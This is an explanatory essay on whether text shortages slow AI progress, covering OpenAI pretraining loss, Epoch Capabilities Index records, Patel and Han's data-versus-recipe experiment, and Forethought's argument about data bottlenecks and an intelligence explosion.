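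Nobody knows how much further the loss can fall, because the E of the scaling law, the part of the loss that no model can remove, is unknown for OpenAI's code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get there from 0.732 in about two and a half to four months at the 2026 rate, or in one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier rate.

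### GPT-4o and o3: similar loss, very different abilities

The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the models became much more useful. Anthropic compared losses with scores on its own capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures. The last column comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

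| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict unseen code almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 higher on Epoch AI's. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 reduced the loss, or prediction error, 14 times as much as o3 did but gained about half as many points. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Anthropic also found that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

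The comparison doesn't show that o3's gain required no data. Reinforcement learning needs checkable tasks, which people usually have to design, and o3 also writes far more text per question than GPT-4o does. But extra web text can't explain the difference, because its effect would have shown up in the loss.

A laboratory might hope to keep improving its models through post-training alone. Larsen and colleagues speculate that today's base models could already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, but they say it is unclear to what extent further post-training depends on better pretraining. In DeepSeek's early trials, reinforcement learning barely improved the smaller models, which suggests that the base model does matter.

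### The Epoch Capabilities Index through 2026

Reasoning models also sped up progress. Since OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found signs of faster progress on three of four measures, seemingly because of reasoning models. These models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before.

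The rise continued into 2026. The table shows the models that set new records on the index from December 2025 to June 2026.

| Model | Date | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
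| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

That is 7.4 points in six months, or about 15 a year. The intervals are too wide to show whether any single step was unusually large.

Capabilities sped up in 2024, more than a year before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. For that period, the forecast of a text shortage could have been right about pretraining but a poor guide to AI progress. Forethought takes roughly this view, saying that a lack of good web text probably held progress back in 2025, compared with a world that had more of it, but that reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up.

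### Patel and Han's comparison of better data with better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han used public materials from 2019 to 2025 to separate the effect of data from that of model design. For each year, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public corpus of training text from the same period. They then trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus, varying one while holding the other constant, with compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

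| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo 2 |
| Corpus | OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted | Corpora such as UltraFineWeb, selected from scrapes of the whole web by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model |

The recipes differed in many details, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), how the model tracks word order, and the random values it starts from. Patel and Han could not rank the results by loss, because a model predicts text best when the text resembles its training data. They instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Such scores are noisy, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

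At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the improvements in data were worth 12.0 times the compute and the improvements in recipes 3.7 times. In other words, a model trained on the newest corpus could match one trained on the 2019 corpus with about a twelfth of the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, and simply adding the effect of the recipe to the effect of the corpus accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. If they multiply, the total is

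12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44 times

over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to divide up gains that multiply, data accounts for about two thirds.

The experiment mainly tests data quality, because a balanced run at 10¹⁹ FLOPs uses only 5.8 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could have supplied without repeating any text. The newer corpora helped because of their content, whether clearer writing or subjects that Reddit users had rarely linked to.

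### What the experiment says about much larger models

A balanced model at 10¹⁹ FLOPs has about 290 million parameters. The Claude models of 2026 may have used millions of times more compute, and Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over unchanged. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its training text displaces something useful, whereas a large model may be able to absorb the junk and still learn from the rest.

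They also think the figure of 3.7 understates what better model designs have achieved. Much of that research was mainly meant to make large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A technique that keeps a run on 100,000 chips from failing doesn't improve a small model that would have trained well without it. So the experiment can't support the claim that data explains most of the progress in leading models.

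The benchmarks are another limitation. OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions, and the newest corpora were selected by classifiers trained to find text that improves scores. If the classifiers learned from similar tests, some of the 12-fold gain may come from training on text that resembles the benchmark, as with the rewritten question-and-answer text in WRAP. Easy questions show little about how models handle long programming tasks or original mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic also likely use better data than the public corpora.

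Even with these limits, this is the most direct evidence on the subject. OpenAI's loss shows that pretraining improved, but not why. Patel and Han show one reason it can improve, at a scale where text was not scarce.

### Why better data helps when the amount of text is fixed

The D in the scaling law counts tokens regardless of their content, but the constant B, which sets how much a shortage of tokens raises the loss, depends on the text. A developer who removes spam and duplicated menus from a corpus, or recovers passages that a crude scraper garbled, can get a lower loss from the same number of tokens without anyone writing new text.

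In balanced training, text and model size each grow with the square root of compute. For these small models, the 12-fold gain from better corpora was therefore equivalent to training a model about 3.5 times larger on about 3.5 times as much text of 2019 quality. Training sets grew 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, and at that rate they grow 3.5-fold in 17 months. So six years of better selection were worth about a year and a half of growth in quantity, which is useful but not enough to replace that growth.

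Selection also becomes more expensive as training runs get larger. Suppose a developer has 100 trillion distinct tokens and can train either on all of them or on the best tenth. The formula by Muennighoff and colleagues for the value of repeated text gives these results:

| Tokens processed in training | Value of the whole corpus, in fresh tokens | Value of the best tenth, in fresh tokens | How much better the selected text must be to pay off |
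|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | any improvement |
| 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 78 trillion | 1.3 times |
| 400 trillion | 372 trillion | 149 trillion | 2.5 times |

In the first row, the developer can't train on all the text anyway, so it may as well use the best. In the last row, keeping only the best tenth means training on the same text 40 times, and the formula probably understates the harm from that much repetition. Patel and Han similarly point out that discarding text most hurts a laboratory that overtrains, meaning that it trains a small model on a huge number of tokens.

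The supply of improvements is limited too, because developers can't keep raising the quality of a fixed body of text by choosing from it. Once they have found the best pages, they need to rewrite text, commission new human work or use text that models have produced and checked. Patel and Han did not test machine-written text. They say they have no particular reason to expect it to disappoint, but if it does, the main source of pretraining progress would stall. But they also cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that choosing data is easy to automate, since an AI system could train small models on many candidate mixtures and keep whatever works.

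### How much more data models need than people

Patel's wider worry is that models need far more data than people do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or roughly 290 million tokens. Llama 3's training corpus was about 50,000 times as large.

The comparison isn't fair in every respect. People also learn from seeing, touching and trying things, and they inherit a brain shaped by evolution. A model learns far more facts, languages and programming libraries than any person. But the gap remains when both have to learn a single new skill. Forethought, which is more optimistic than Patel about the consequences, agrees that today's models need much more data than a person to learn one and are worse at applying what they learn in new situations.

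Because of this gap, a laboratory has to collect or build many examples of every kind of work, which is expensive. But the human brain manages with much less data, so the present need isn't a law of nature. Kim and colleagues made progress on reducing it with their ensembles, which by extrapolation could get about five times as much out of a fixed corpus as the ordinary method. Closing a 50,000-fold gap would take between six and seven successive gains of that size.

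### Forethought's argument that shortages slow progress without stopping it

Forethought's essay is about a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and each generation helps build a better one more quickly. Sceptics object that this process would run out of data. Forethought accepts that data shortages already reduce what laboratories gain from larger pretraining runs, but thinks they would not stop progress from accelerating.

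The argument is that software progress lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute and less data, so a forecast based on it doesn't require the amount of text to keep growing. Researchers need many experiments to find better methods, but they can use the same text in every one. The amount of text therefore becomes less of a problem once AI systems do the research.

Quality is a harder problem. So far, developers have mainly improved their data towards what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best work that experts have produced or can demonstrate. Filtering removes text far below that level, and paying a former banker to build financial models adds text close to it. Developers can't collect data above the ceiling from people, so a model would have to produce better examples than any it had seen, by thinking for a long time about each one, or learn from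 tasks that are easier to set and check than to solve. Because reinforcement learning already produces some results beyond human level, Forethought expects this to work, but more slowly.

Models have little text to learn from when an idea is new. A model understands the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. If AI researchers invent a replacement, the first model to use it will have only a few papers to learn from. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". Developers could make up for it by generating a large and varied set of examples, or by finding training methods that need fewer examples.

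Forethought then argues that these handicaps are about equally large at every stage, so they lengthen the process but don't stop progress from speeding up. Suppose three successive generations of AI would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months to develop. If data problems make each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months.

The weak point is the assumption that the handicap stays constant. If it grew by half with each generation, to 1.5, 2.25 and then about 3.4 times, all three generations would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought's reason to expect a constant handicap is that every new idea starts out equally undocumented and every generation above the ceiling has to make its own examples. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it because the situation hasn't occurred yet.

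The argument also applies only once AI research has been automated. Forethought says that data shortages might significantly delay that automation, depending on how well reinforcement learning generalises. There is plenty of code to learn from, but little data that records good judgement about which experiment to run. So the essay's title, which says that data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion, doesn't rule out that they could delay one.

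### Where Patel, Forethought and Lambert disagree

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects expects progress to be rapid but uneven. His view is close to what Patel and Forethought think about the present, and much of the apparent disagreement arises because they are talking about different shortages.

Lambert argued in 2024 that rich companies could buy text or generate it. Forethought says limited text already reduces the benefit of scaling. Both can be right, because a company can have enough text to keep improving its models and still gain less from each new token than it once did. The 2026 losses support Lambert's view that pretraining could continue, but they can't show how much faster it would have progressed with a second internet's worth of text. Patel and Han leave open whether machine-written text can make up the difference. A laboratory could settle that by training two large models that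 differ only in their machine-written text, but no leading laboratory has published such a test.

They differ more over quality. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often extend past growth in training efficiency, and Forethought concedes that much of that growth may have come from better data. Patel and Han's result, published on the same day as Forethought's essay, implies that if data improvements stopped at the human ceiling and only recipe improvements continued, efficiency would grow 1.24-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold. Doubling it would take about three years instead of one. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

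That threefold slowdown is close to a worst case, because it assumes that data stops improving completely and that leading models gain as little from better designs as the small models did. Forethought also points out that data in many fields has been approaching the human ceiling for some time, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026, which suggests no slowdown so far. But predicting existing code tests how well a model has learned from human work, so this result doesn't show whether progress will slow beyond that point.

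The main factual dispute is about coverage, or whether models will keep needing many examples of each kind of work. If they do, Patel's gap means that laboratories will have to build tasks for each occupation. Progress would then be fast where examples are plentiful or results are easy to check, and slow elsewhere, which is the unevenness Lambert expects. R1-Zero was an early example, with strong mathematics and weak everyday answers. An average such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can hide this unevenness.

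Forethought expects AI research itself to solve this problem by finding a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. It notes that the learning method behind AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind game-playing system, worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. With such a method, a laboratory could record 1,000 people in each job for four months and train on more than 300 years of experience per job. Today's models would probably learn much less from that amount. Forethought is unsure how much the data efficiency of training has improved over time.

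Even an AI that learns efficiently would need access to the work it is learning. AI companies now usually promise business customers that they will never train on their data, because that data may be what keeps a firm ahead of its competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay firms enough to change this, or train a private model for each firm, and guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. But managers may refuse to sell their firm's data, and employees may not want to record their work to train AI that would replace them.
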